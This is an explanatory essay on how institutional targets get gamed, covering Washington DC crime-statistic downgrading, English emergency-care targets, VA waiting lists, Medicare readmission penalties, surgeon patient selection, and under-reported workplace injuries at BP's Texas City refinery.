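Mayor Muriel Bowser asked the Inspector General in December 2025 to examine the allegations. Because other investigations were under way, the Inspector General chose to examine the department's controls instead. The report, published on 28 July 2026, described a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of those controls between 2015 and 2025. It did not assess whether the published figures were accurate.

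The summary in WTOP News's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026) stated that the Inspector General had found "no evidence of intentional manipulation". This is misleading because the inspection never tested the counts, so it could not have ruled out manipulation. Some staff also told inspectors that supervisors influenced classifications to match the crime trends they expected or wanted.

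The department accepted all five of the Inspector General's recommendations. It is creating an office to audit reports, has restricted who can edit them, and expects the new checks to be fully running by the start of 2027. The office will be independent of patrol but part of the chief of police's executive office, so it should be better protected from district commanders than from a chief who wants lower numbers.

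The department refused to compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports, which was part of the first recommendation. It argued that call handlers use broad categories, don't know the criminal code, and often describe an event differently from the officer who later attends. The Inspector General agreed that such differences are not errors but still wanted the comparison, because it can reveal calls that never led to a report. The English audit found most of its missing crimes among such calls.

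### How far crime in Washington really fell

Police figures show that recorded violent crime fell by 54% in two years. Marimon's *Reported Violent Gun Crime Trends* lists 5,336 offences in 2023, 3,467 in 2024 (a 35% fall) and 2,473 in 2025.

The true fall in crime could be smaller than the published one. Suppose violent offences that people reported fell by 30%, from 5,000 to 3,500, while the share that officers filed in the public categories fell from 90% to 80%. The published count would then fall by 38%, from 4,500 to 2,800, which would overstate a real improvement.

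FBI data offer a partial check. The department sends its reports to the FBI's national system, which applies its own definitions and covers dozens of offences that the daily report omits. An assault moved out of the nine public categories may therefore still appear in the FBI's figures. The crime analyst Jeff Asher pointed out in August 2025 that the FBI's figures showed violent crime in Washington falling by about 10% in 2024, compared with 35% in the police department's public figures.

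The gap between the police and FBI figures is a reason to suspect manipulation, but not a measure of it. The FBI's category of aggravated assault is broader than the police category of assault with a dangerous weapon, and the FBI counts victims rather than incidents and includes cases from other agencies. The FBI's data also come largely from the same officers, so they are not fully independent, and a crime that nobody recorded is missing from both sets of figures.

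Homicides are much harder to hide. Comparing figures from the Metropolitan Police Department's *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) with Marimon's totals can show whether recorded violence fell faster than homicides.

| Year | Homicides | Recorded violent crimes | Homicides per 100 violent crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 160 | 4,127 | 3.9 |
| 2021 | 226 | 4,094 | 5.5 |
| 2023 | 274 | 5,336 | 5.1 |
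| 2024 | 187 | 3,467 | 5.4 |
| 2025 | 127 | 2,473 | 5.1 |

Between 2023 and 2025, homicides and recorded violent crime both fell by 54%. If the police had hidden a growing share of non-fatal violence in those years, the ratio in the last column should have risen, but it did not. This is the best evidence that most of the recorded fall in violence was real, but it is imprecise. With so few homicides, chance alone could move the ratio by about a fifth in either direction, and attacks becoming less deadly could have masked some hidden assaults.

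The ratio did rise earlier. The R Street Institute commentary *DC violence has grown far more deadly, despite Dems claiming 30-year low* cites a 38% increase in the lethality of Washington's violent crime between 2018 and 2024. Attacks may have become deadlier, or the police may have recorded fewer of the attacks people survived. But the table shows that the whole rise had happened by 2021, so Smith's briefings can't have caused it.

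Hospital records would be a useful third check, because emergency doctors don't report to the police chief. The Democratic staff cite the city's data on emergency visits for firearm injuries as evidence that crime fell, but they give no figures. Even good hospital data would omit shots that hit nobody, which are the cases that "endangerment with a firearm" covers.

None of these checks provides much evidence about theft, and a single captain accounted for 360 downgraded theft reports. The published fall in theft therefore deserves less confidence than the fall in violence.

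The distortion also affects who can claim credit for falling crime. In Fox 5 DC's *Pirro says Trump reduced DC crime 'more than originally thought'*, Pirro argued that the President had reduced crime by more than people realised, because earlier crime was higher than the police had recorded. That follows only if recording became more complete after federal forces arrived in August 2025. If officers kept misfiling the same share of crimes, the recorded percentage fall was about right.

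Crime recording probably became stricter in 2026. The department began compulsory classification training in February and restricted editing rights in April. By mid-May, according to The Washington Times, homicides were down 36% on the year before and robberies 26%, but assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37%. Officers may have begun using that category for assaults they would previously have classified differently, although a real increase is also possible. The Council on Criminal Justice, in *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026), found that six of the eight offences it could track fell by at least 10% in the first half of the year. These are still police figures, but a continued fall under closer scrutiny makes it less likely that refiling explains most of the earlier fall.

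## How hospital targets are met with and without better care

Police officers lowered their crime figures by misfiling offences or not recording them, but hospital staff can improve a figure while keeping every record accurate. They can choose when a waiting time starts, treat patients under a category that isn't counted, or operate on people who would probably have survived anyway. Hospitals also provide some of the best evidence that a target with harsh penalties can save lives. One English target seems to have both encouraged gaming and saved lives.

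### England's four-hour and eight-minute targets

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each English health organisation a star rating, a single score based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers whose organisations scored badly risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror".

One target required accident and emergency (A&E) departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. The reported share of patients who spent longer than that in A&E fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Another target required ambulance services to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the star ratings, some services reported reaching just 40% in time. By the end of the first year in which their ratings depended on this target, the worst service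 reported nearly 70%.

Some of the ambulance improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes, which left a suspicious spike at the eight-minute mark. Services also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they counted. Some classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would have brought more responses under eight minutes at the expense of rural patients.

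A&E departures also peaked at four hours, though less sharply. This peak is harder to interpret, because staff may have altered the recorded times or hurried to treat patients before the deadline. Researchers have since used such bunching to measure gaming, as in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, but a peak alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Other tactics changed what happened to patients. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing those patients within four hours. The patients waited just as long, and the queuing ambulances could not answer other calls. A separate target limited the wait for a hospital bed to 12 hours, and some hospitals responded by putting trolleys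 in hallways and counting them as beds.

Patients' accounts suggest a smaller improvement than the official figures. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96% of A&E patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey reported this. Two years earlier, the survey figure had been 69%. Patients can misremember times, and dissatisfied ones may be more likely to respond, but the rise in the survey figure is some evidence that waits did get shorter.

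### Evidence that the targets worked

The best early evidence comes from waiting times for planned operations. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had officially been waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waits in those three countries had generally not improved since 2000. All four countries had tax-funded health services with a shared history, but only England published star ratings and punished managers for missing targets.

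The government judged English hospitals on figures the hospitals supplied themselves. Nobody checked these figures systematically, which Bevan and Hood criticise as an "audit hole". The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that nine hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Spot checks at 41 trusts later found deliberate misreporting at three. Cheating on that scale is serious but probably could not have produced such a large gap between England and its neighbours.

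The economist Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010). They concluded that the targets cut waiting times, and they found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care or sent patients home in worse health. This is evidence against the fear, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that paying for one task draws effort away from the rest.

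Such averages can hide severe harm at individual hospitals. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to its clinical incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood think this is probably an underestimate.

The most convincing defence of the four-hour target is *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), which uses the peak in departures around four hours to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. The target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more patients, perhaps partly because admission ends the measured wait. Deaths fell by 14%.

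That result matters because recording false departure times can't reduce deaths. The reason deaths fell is less certain. Gruber and colleagues found the largest reductions among groups of patients whose waits fell most, while extra admissions made no clear difference. They acknowledge in their VoxEU summary that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

A separate study of more than five million English patients linked waits of over five hours to a higher risk of death. It estimated one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours (Scimex, *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*). In *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, Black (2022) used the study to argue against a plan to abolish the four-hour target.

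This evidence is weaker than Gruber and colleagues' because very ill patients may wait longer while doctors investigate. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, deprivation and other illnesses, but could not fully account for how sick people were when they arrived, as Trust the Evidence's *The NHS's Most Dangerous Waiting List Is in A&E* notes. The same caution applies to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's estimate, based on that study, that 15,860 deaths in England in 2025 were associated with long waits.

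The four-hour target probably improved care overall, though by less than the official figures suggested. Working out how much of a particular hospital's reported improvement was real would require measurements its A&E managers don't control, such as ambulance crews' arrival logs, patients' accounts and deaths among everyone who attended.

### Emergency waits in 2026

The government lowered the four-hour requirement from 98% to 95% in 2010, and England last met it nationally in 2015. The interim target for March 2026 was 78%. Hospitals reached 77.1%, their best result since July 2021, according to NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026). By July the figure had fallen to 75.4%, according to NHS England's *NHS keeps its cool as temperatures and demand soar*.

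The share of patients waiting 12 hours or more has tripled since Covid, even as the four-hour figure has gradually improved, according to a National Audit Office finding reported by Wilkinson (2026) in *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised*. More than 1.7 million people waited that long in a year. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's statement *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (2026) reports over 170,000 such waits in October 2026 alone.

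The target itself may contribute to this. Once a patient has waited five hours, treating them quickly no longer improves the four-hour figure, so a manager gains more by hurrying someone who has waited three. But a shortage of beds would produce the same pattern, because patients who need a bed must wait for somebody else to leave, while those who can go home don't have to. In September 2026 about 13,600 beds a day held patients who were well enough to leave, according to NHS England's *Ominous signs of winter pressure growing* (2026).

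The number of long waits also depends on whether they are measured from arrival or from the decision to admit. NHS Confederation's *NHS waiting lists fall but patients facing record waits in A&Es* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 71,517 patients waited more than 12 hours for a bed after a doctor decided to admit them, while 192,168 spent more than 12 hours in A&E after arriving. The larger figure includes people who eventually went home, so the difference isn't all uncounted waits for beds. But a hospital can lower the smaller figure by taking longer to decide, so time since arrival is the safer measure.

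Comparing England with its neighbours is also harder now. *Royal College warns of worst January on record for A&E waits* (Jones, 2026) reports that 49.3% of patients in Wales waited four hours or longer in January. *Long waits in A&E rise sharply* (The Independent, 2026) puts England's figure at 27.5%, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of department.

Some of the measures themselves have improved. NHS England now publishes an average response time for ambulance calls such as suspected strokes and heart attacks, which was 26 minutes 18 seconds in March 2026. An average has no cut-off, so taking 30 seconds off one recorded time barely changes the result. In April, the Royal College of Physicians expected the first national figures on patients treated in corridors to be published within a month (RCP, 2026). These would make it harder for hospitals to hide a bed shortage by treating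 patients in corridors.

### Waiting lists in Phoenix and England

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, had a target of seeing new patients within 14 days. Managers' performance reviews and bonuses depended partly on waiting times. The department measured each wait from the patient's "desired date", which a scheduler typed in. If the next free appointment was three months away, the scheduler could offer it and then record that day as the desired date, which made the official wait zero.

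In 2014 Sam Foote, a retired doctor from the VA's Phoenix hospital, helped expose secret waiting lists there. The VA's Inspector General reconstructed the waits of 226 patients from their records. They had waited an average of 115 days for their first primary care appointment, but the hospital had reported an average of 24. About 1,700 other veterans were waiting for appointments without being on the official list.

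The problem extended beyond Phoenix. In a national audit that June, 13% of the schedulers interviewed said someone had told them to enter a date other than the one the patient had requested. The auditors also concluded that the VA didn't have enough appointments to meet the 14-day target. When managers can't meet a target honestly, a bonus for meeting it mostly rewards falsification, however much they care about patients.

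Early press reports linked the delays to at least 40 deaths. The Inspector General later reviewed the cases of more than 3,000 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays. Six of them had died, but proving that delay had killed them was much harder than proving that records were false, and the Inspector General could not do so conclusively.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put VA health care on its list of high-risk programmes in 2015 and kept it there in its 2025 update. Under rules adopted in 2019, waiting times also help decide which patients can see a private doctor at the VA's expense. A veteran whose wait is measured from an inaccurate start date can therefore lose this option.

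England's waiting list for planned treatment may be a milder example. It fell from a record 7.77 million treatments in September 2023 to 7.29 million in December 2025. The Independent reports that NHS England paid hospitals £18.8 million between April and September 2025 for "validation exercises", which remove people who no longer need treatment, have declined it or have died. These removals make the list more accurate, but the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, argued that the balance between referrals and treatments had barely changed, so much of the fall came from other causes, such as removals.

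The list was back up to 7.4 million by August 2026. Publishing separate figures for people treated and people removed would show how much of any future fall is due to care. Phoning a random sample of those removed would show whether they still needed care.

### Returning to hospital without a readmission

Hospitals can also improve a figure by changing a patient's official status. Since October 2012 Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65, has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days of discharge. Only inpatient admissions count as returns. If a patient comes back and spends a night "under observation", the stay doesn't count, because Medicare classes the patient as an outpatient, even though they may be in an ordinary hospital bed.

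Readmissions fell after Congress created the programme in 2010. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (2022) reexamined 8.9 million hospitalisations. Counting only inpatient stays, it found that the readmission rate fell by 1.48 percentage points. When it also counted observation stays, both as first visits and as returns, the rate fell by 0.66 points, and it no longer found an association with the programme.

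More than half of the apparent improvement therefore disappears in a fuller count. Hospitals may have been trying to avoid the penalties, but they also had another reason to use observation, because Medicare's auditors were reclaiming payments for short inpatient stays they considered unnecessary. Observation may be good care for the patient, but a regulator who looked only at the penalised measure would have greatly overestimated how many people were staying out of hospital.

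A more serious accusation is that the penalties led hospitals to turn away people who needed a bed, and that some of them died. Several studies support it:

- Wadhera and colleagues (2018) examined about eight million Medicare hospitalisations. Deaths within 30 days of discharge for heart failure were already rising by about 0.3 percentage points between the two periods before the programme. They then rose by about 0.5 points in each of the next two periods. Deaths after pneumonia also accelerated, but deaths after heart attacks did not.
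- Gupta and colleagues (2018) followed about 115,000 heart-failure patients in a hospital registry. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6%.
- A study of 124,287 heart-failure records, which *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* summarises, also found higher mortality once the penalties began.

Other studies found no such harm. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* covered the same three conditions from 2006 to 2014. It also found that deaths after discharge had risen for heart failure and pneumonia, but the trend did not change when the government announced the programme or when it started. Deaths in hospital fell over the same years, so some deaths may have happened later, after the patient had gone home. For heart attacks, *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among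 Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared deaths with the number expected from earlier trends. White patients' death rate was about as expected, and black patients' was 1.5 percentage points lower than expected.

The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the penalties. Nearly all large hospitals entered the programme together, so there was no good comparison group, and estimates depend on how researchers extend the earlier trend. Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017) avoided part of this problem by comparing hospitals with one another. If refusing readmissions killed patients, deaths should have risen most where readmissions fell most. They found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. The programme may still have caused harm at particular hospitals, but the evidence that it raised deaths nationally is not strong.

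Medicare is extending the readmission calculation to patients in privately run Medicare Advantage plans, starting with penalties for the 2027 fiscal year, but observation stays still don't count as readmissions. Medicare also publishes a separate measure called "excess days in acute care", which includes emergency visits and observation stays as well as readmissions. If a hospital does well on readmissions but badly on excess days, it has probably changed how returning patients are classified more than how often they return.

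### Choosing patients who are likely to survive

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery, and individual surgeons' rates soon afterwards. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Only about 2% of patients die, so a single extra death can badly damage a surgeon's results for the year, and the easiest way to avoid one is to refuse the riskiest patients.

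Suppose a hospital has 200 lower-risk patients and 20 high-risk ones, but can operate on only 200 people. Lower-risk patients have a 1% chance of dying with or without surgery. High-risk patients have a 10% chance with surgery and a 20% chance without it.

| | Lower-risk operations | High-risk operations | Deaths after surgery | Published death rate | Deaths among all 220 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
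| Accepts high-risk patients | 180 | 20 | 3.8 | 1.9% | 4 |
| Refuses high-risk patients | 200 | 0 | 2 | 1.0% | 6 |

The published rate nearly halves while total deaths rise by half. New York adjusted its rates for how ill patients were, which gave less reason to refuse very ill patients. But the adjustment could use only what hospitals recorded, and a surgeon can notice frailty that the forms don't record. The adjustment also gave hospitals a reason to record more illnesses. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the share of New York bypass patients with reported chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to 17% in the programme's early years.

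Defenders could point to good results. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% in three years. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths after bypass fell faster there than nationally, that elderly heart-attack patients became more likely to receive the operation, and that the number of New Yorkers leaving the state for surgery had not risen.

In *Is More Information Better?* (working paper 2002, journal version 2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues argued that studies of surgery patients could not settle the matter, because surgeons choose whom to operate on. They instead followed elderly heart-attack patients, a group surgeons do not select, in New York and Pennsylvania from 1987 to 1994 and compared them with patients in other states. They measured how sick patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

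Between 1990 and 1994, the cost of bypass patients' hospital care in the year before admission fell by 7% in the two reporting states, New York and Pennsylvania, and hardly changed elsewhere. Among heart-attack patients, it rose by similar amounts everywhere. Surgeons in the reporting states had therefore shifted towards healthier patients. They also did more bypasses on heart-attack patients, but all of the increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before.

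Those healthier patients gained no measurable health benefit. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points. The evidence on deaths was weaker, because mortality among these patients rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when reporting took effect but did not rise significantly under another.

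When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, they found lower mortality, as the favourable studies had. The publication policy looks successful when researchers count only patients who had the operation, but harmful when they count everyone who might have needed it.

There are good objections to this study. Sick patients may have used the reports to find better hospitals, and Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) points out that this is hard to separate from surgeons' choice of patients. Dranove and colleagues themselves found sicker patients moving to teaching hospitals, which is a benefit if those hospitals are better. When they allowed for a separate long-term trend in the two states, the effects on treatment largely disappeared, but the effects on health did not. They stress that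 their data cover only the first few years, before weaker surgeons had time to improve or leave the field.

Later evidence supports the concern about selection. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes avoiding high-risk patients as the most consistently documented unintended consequence of publishing results. In one survey it cites, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a bypass on a high-risk patient than an equally risky operation whose results the state didn't publish.

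Research on cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood, is more mixed. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that patients in states with public reporting received mechanical heart support less often and died in hospital more often. But the difference in deaths was not statistically significant among patients whose shock followed a heart attack.

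In 2006, New York began leaving patients in shock out of its published angioplasty results. This reduces the reason to refuse them, but the public also learns less about their care. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, not only those who have a particular operation. A hospital could not then improve its death rate by withholding surgery from people who needed it.

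### Why more incident reports can be good news

Hospitals also count the patient-safety incidents that staff report, such as a wrong dose or a fall. A rising count often means that staff have become more willing to report incidents, even though it looks alarming.

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. A second researcher, who didn't know the error counts, then interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The more open units generally had more recorded errors. Eight units is a small sample, but the result shows how a ranking based on recorded errors can place safer units below more dangerous ones.

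Voluntary reports are especially easy to misread because they capture so little of the harm. Classen and colleagues (2011) reviewed 795 patient records at three US hospitals and found 393 adverse events by all methods combined. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four, or about 1%. If staff began reporting 2% of adverse events instead of 1%, while the true number of events fell by a fifth, the number of reports would rise by 60%.

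More reports don't prove that a hospital is safer. Howell and colleagues (2015) analysed nearly six million incident reports from English hospitals and found no significant association between reporting rates and death rates. But hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims, and staff reported more where the hospital kept reports confidential and told them what happened as a result. A rise in reports is most encouraging when it consists mainly of near misses and harmless errors, and independent reviews of patient records find no increase in serious harm.

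Ranking hospitals by low incident counts would penalise the ones that look hardest for their own mistakes. In 2000 St George's hospital in London twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. A hospital that kept quiet about similar results would have ranked higher.

English regulators have tried to avoid this. In the mid-2010s the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, treated an unusually low number of incident reports as a possible warning sign. In 2024 NHS England finished replacing its national reporting system with Learn from Patient Safety Events, which records incidents differently, so a change in the number of reports across the switch is weak evidence of a change in safety.

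NHS England began publishing league tables of hospital trusts in September 2025. Their safety measures include infections and staff's answers to survey questions about raising concerns, which is a better choice than the number of incidents. But the rankings give managers a reason to influence those answers, so it would be sensible to check whether staff who say they feel safe raising concerns actually do so.

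## How low injury rates can hide unreported injuries and major hazards

Industrial employers depend on staff reports as much as hospitals do, but many of them reward staff for having few injuries to report. Their usual headline metric is the recordable injury rate:

recordable injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. A company with three recordable injuries in 350,000 hours has a rate of 1.71. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, counts an injury as recordable if the worker loses consciousness, needs more than first aid, misses work, or moves to restricted duties or another job. The rate gives a death the same weight as a cut that needs stitches.

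Clients use the injury rate to choose contractors, insurers use it to set premiums, and companies use it to judge managers. OSHA inspects workplaces more often if they have many injuries, and exempts some employers with good safety systems and low rates from routine inspections.

The Government Accountability Office surveyed American manufacturers in 2010. Its report, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), found that clients had asked nearly a third of the manufacturers that did contract work for their injury rates. Of the manufacturers asked, 38% rewarded workers for low injury rates, compared with 13% of the rest. Pressure from clients may not explain the whole difference, because large manufacturers were more likely to have such reward schemes and clients may also ask them for their injury rates more often.

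### How an injury drops out of the rate

GAO estimated that 22% of manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. Nearly three-quarters of these manufacturers gave rewards for having no reported injuries.

Suppose each member of a 20-person team gets $100 if nobody reports an injury all year. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs the other 19 a total of $1,900. After that first report, the prize is gone, so the next injured worker loses nothing by reporting. The prize therefore mainly discourages the first report of the year, which would end the team's perfect record.

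Workers may also fear punishment. About 69% of manufacturers had systems for disciplining unsafe behaviour, and 56% tested workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident. Disciplining everyone who works without protective gear need not affect reporting, but disciplining only those who get hurt gives them a reason to hide their injuries. Union officials gave GAO the example of making workers who report injuries wear an orange vest.

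Employers can also change how an injury counts. If an injured worker returns the next day on light duties, the injury is still recordable, but it doesn't count towards the lost-time rate, another common headline metric. In US statistics, injuries with days off fell from 3.3 to 1.8 per 100 full-time workers between 1990 and 2000, while those with only restricted work rose from 0.7 to 1.2. Even if that whole rise came from injuries that would once have meant days off, it would account for only a third of the fall. Light duties can also help people recover, so some of the shift may have been good for workers.

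To keep an injury out of the recordable rate, a company usually has to treat it with first aid only, which gives its clinic a reason to choose a bandage over stitches. It can also classify employees as independent contractors, whose injuries it doesn't have to record. At least 14% of construction employers in Massachusetts misclassified workers this way.

### How many injuries go unrecorded

Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) measured under-reporting at a large construction site in the north-western United States. One insurance programme covered the 38 contractors they studied, so they could compare each contractor's official injury log with its workers' medical claims. The logs showed 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year. The claims showed another 10.90 that should have been logged but were not, so the contractors had recorded less than a quarter of eligible injuries.

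Probst and colleagues also surveyed 1,390 employees about their companies' safety climate, meaning how seriously the companies took safety. Contractors with a poor safety climate had failed to report 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% for those with a good one. At those rates, a contractor with a poor climate and 14 injuries per 100 workers would report about 2.7 of them, while one with a good climate and 7 injuries per 100 workers would report about 3.7. A client who relied on the published rates would therefore hire the contractor with twice as many injuries.

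These results come from a single site and don't prove that the poor climate caused the omissions, but other evidence also suggests substantial under-recording. Glazner and colleagues examined compensation claims at the 433 companies that built Denver International Airport and found an injury rate twice the official rate for that industry and area, although the two sources may not have counted exactly the same injuries. Neither comparison includes injuries that left no record. Researchers can sometimes estimate how many there were from the overlap between two lists of injuries, a method called capture-recapture.

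It is less clear how much of this under-reporting is due to prizes. GAO found only six American studies of safety incentives from the previous decade, and all had serious limitations. Two examined reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one of these, a survey of nurses in two states, tested rewards for low injury rates, and it relied on the nurses' impressions of how often people reported injuries. Several experts GAO interviewed thought such rewards discourage reporting, but researchers seldom have the medical records needed to check.

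The evidence about drug testing is slightly better. Morantz and Mas (2008) found signs at a large retail chain that drug tests after accidents discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. Three of the four studies GAO reviewed on safety culture and reporting found that workers were more likely to report injuries where the culture was good. An employer that abolishes its prizes but still makes life unpleasant for anyone who reports an injury may therefore do little to improve reporting.

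### What US rules allow

US law forbids employers to punish workers for reporting injuries, but it doesn't ban prizes for low injury rates. In 2012 OSHA recommended rewarding participation instead, for example by giving T-shirts to safety committee members or small rewards for safety suggestions, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012).

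A regulation OSHA adopted in 2016 requires employers to have an injury-reporting procedure that would not deter a reasonable employee from reporting. It also allows OSHA to act against retaliation without waiting for the worker to complain.

OSHA said in October 2018 that employers could still withhold a prize because somebody reported an injury, as long as they took adequate precautions so that employees felt free to report. If the prize is large, a statement encouraging people to report may not be enough. OSHA's examples of precautions included rewarding workers who identify hazards, training workers in their right to report, and checking how willing they are to do so. It also allowed drug tests to find the cause of an accident if the employer tests everyone whose conduct could have contributed, not only the person who reported being hurt.

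A prize can therefore be legal and still discourage reporting. Aviation reporting schemes offer stronger protection by shielding people from some penalties for their own mistakes if they report them.

### Texas City and the limits of an accurate count

Even a complete injury count can miss the hazards that kill many people at once. Safety engineers distinguish personal safety, which means preventing accidents such as falls that usually hurt one person, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Handrails and sturdy boots reduce injuries, but they don't stop a corroded pipe from leaking.

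On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Flammable liquid then escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All 15 died in or near work trailers, which stood as close as 121 feet to the drum below the stack, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

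The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its final report in March 2007. The report described how refinery managers told a visiting BP executive in July 2004 that the recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Meanwhile, accidental releases of material had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers died at the site in 2004, but BP still increased the site's performance bonuses.

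The refinery also tracked the share of repairs and other process safety tasks it completed on time. This fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The process safety manager noted that the decline began after BP removed the measure from the bonus formula in 2003. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this decline, although pressure to cut spending may have contributed.

Managers received many other warnings. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 reported exceptional fear of a catastrophe, and workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about major accidents. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. BP executives had considered intervening further but held back because the injury rate had improved.

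Some warnings never reached managers. In the previous five years, operators had let the liquid rise above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and nobody reported it. The same business plan acknowledged that people were leaving some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences.

BP appointed a panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker to examine its five American refineries, as the CSB had urged. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had significantly improved personal safety but had mistaken lower injury rates for evidence of good process safety. The panel noted that other companies also relied on injury rates in this way. Its terms of reference excluded assigning blame or investigating the cause of the Texas City explosion, so the CSB's report is better evidence of what went wrong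 there.

The refinery's injury rate may not have been accurate. Workers' bonuses depended on it, as GAO points out, and many feared the consequences of reporting. But BP could not have detected a faulty level gauge from the injury rate, even if the rate had been accurate.

OSHA could also miss major hazards by relying on injury rates. It concentrated on inspecting workplaces where those rates were high, and it carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

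Something similar happened five years later on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time accident. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 workers. Transocean later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on its injury rate and a measure of how severe its incidents could have been. After public criticism, its top executives donated their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

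### Why a year without injuries shows so little

At most workplaces, a year without injuries is weak evidence even of personal safety. If injuries occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance of exactly k injuries in a period is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number to expect in that period. With one expected injury a year, the chance of none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. Among 100 equally safe sites of this kind, about 37 will have no injuries in a given year and about 26 will have two or more.

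The table gives the chance of a perfect record at a site with 100 full-time workers.

| True injury rate | No injuries in one year | No injuries in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 22% |
| 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.01% |

One year with no recorded injuries isn't enough to rule out a true average of nearly three injuries a year. Three such years in a row are much better evidence of a low rate, provided workers report their injuries. If the true average is one injury a year but workers report only half their injuries, the chance of recording none in a year rises from 37% to 61%.

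Small companies may have the strongest reason to hide an injury, even though their injury rates are the least reliable measure of their safety. A contractor with 20 workers and a true rate of 1 injury per 100 workers a year will have no injuries in about 82% of years. In a year with one injury, its rate jumps to 5. If clients refuse to hire contractors with rates above 2, the company can lose its work by reporting that injury.

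For major accidents, even ten years is a short time. A refinery with a 1% chance of a disastrous explosion each year has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. If the yearly chance is 5%, it still has a 60% chance.

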